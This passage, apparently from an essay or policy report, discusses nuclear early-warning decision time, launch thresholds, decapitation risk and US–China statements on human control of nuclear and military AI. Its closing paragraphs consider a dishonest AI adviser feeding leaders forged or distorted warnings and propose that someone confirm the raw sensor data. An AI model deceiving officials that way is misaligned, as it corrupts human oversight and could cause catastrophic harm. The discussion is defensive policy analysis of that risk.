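More time helps almost every other safeguard, since analysts can consult another sensor, trace a report or call back to confirm it. It also makes deception harder, because the deceiver has to keep the false story believable for longer.

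A government can gain time by not planning to launch while enemy missiles are in flight, but it then needs weapons and commanders that would survive a first strike. In the earlier example, a leader should fire before the missiles land only if the chance of an attack is above 91%. If submarines at sea make waiting only a tenth as harmful, the threshold rises to 99%, so fewer false warnings would pass it.

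The main argument against waiting is that the first missiles might kill the leader or cut the links to the submarines. In *Report Release Webinar*, Mahnken, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe a growing threat of this "nuclear decapitation" as Russia and China cooperate more closely. The objection is serious for a government with a fragile command system, but the remedy could be communications that survive an attack and clear rules about who takes over, which would allow a slower decision.

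Agahi notes that AI could also improve how warning staffs process and verify information. This might save minutes, but it would leave more time for checking only if leaders did not use those minutes to decide sooner.

Extra time helps more against fast-moving forgeries and faulty machines than against self-deception, when leaders do not want to know the answer. The American government had months to re-examine Curveball's story but still relied on it. In 1967, Egypt's chief of staff found no Israeli brigades near Syria, but Egypt's deployment continued.

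### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen two years later, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

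The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Bessent's version would also cover conventional strikes. China's wording could mean almost anything. None of these accounts explains how one country could check that the other was keeping its word.

Even if both sides kept such a commitment, it would cover only the last step in the warning chain. A person can still act on false information, as the commanders did when they prepared to board the Chinese ship. A president who follows the 91% rule perfectly will fire if a briefing counts one forged report twice, and better judgement would not prevent this.

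This is why the commitment offers little protection against a dishonest AI adviser, which would not need the power to launch anything. Adding a second official who reads the same briefing would not help much either. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet computer in 1983 partly because his crew had looked at the satellite's pictures and seen no launches. Under a stronger rule, at least one person would have to confirm a warning from the original sensor data, without relying on the AI's summary, before it reached the president. In a missile alert, this might take up a minute or two of the president's time to decide. A government that thought it could not spare that time would first have to change its plans for launching quickly.
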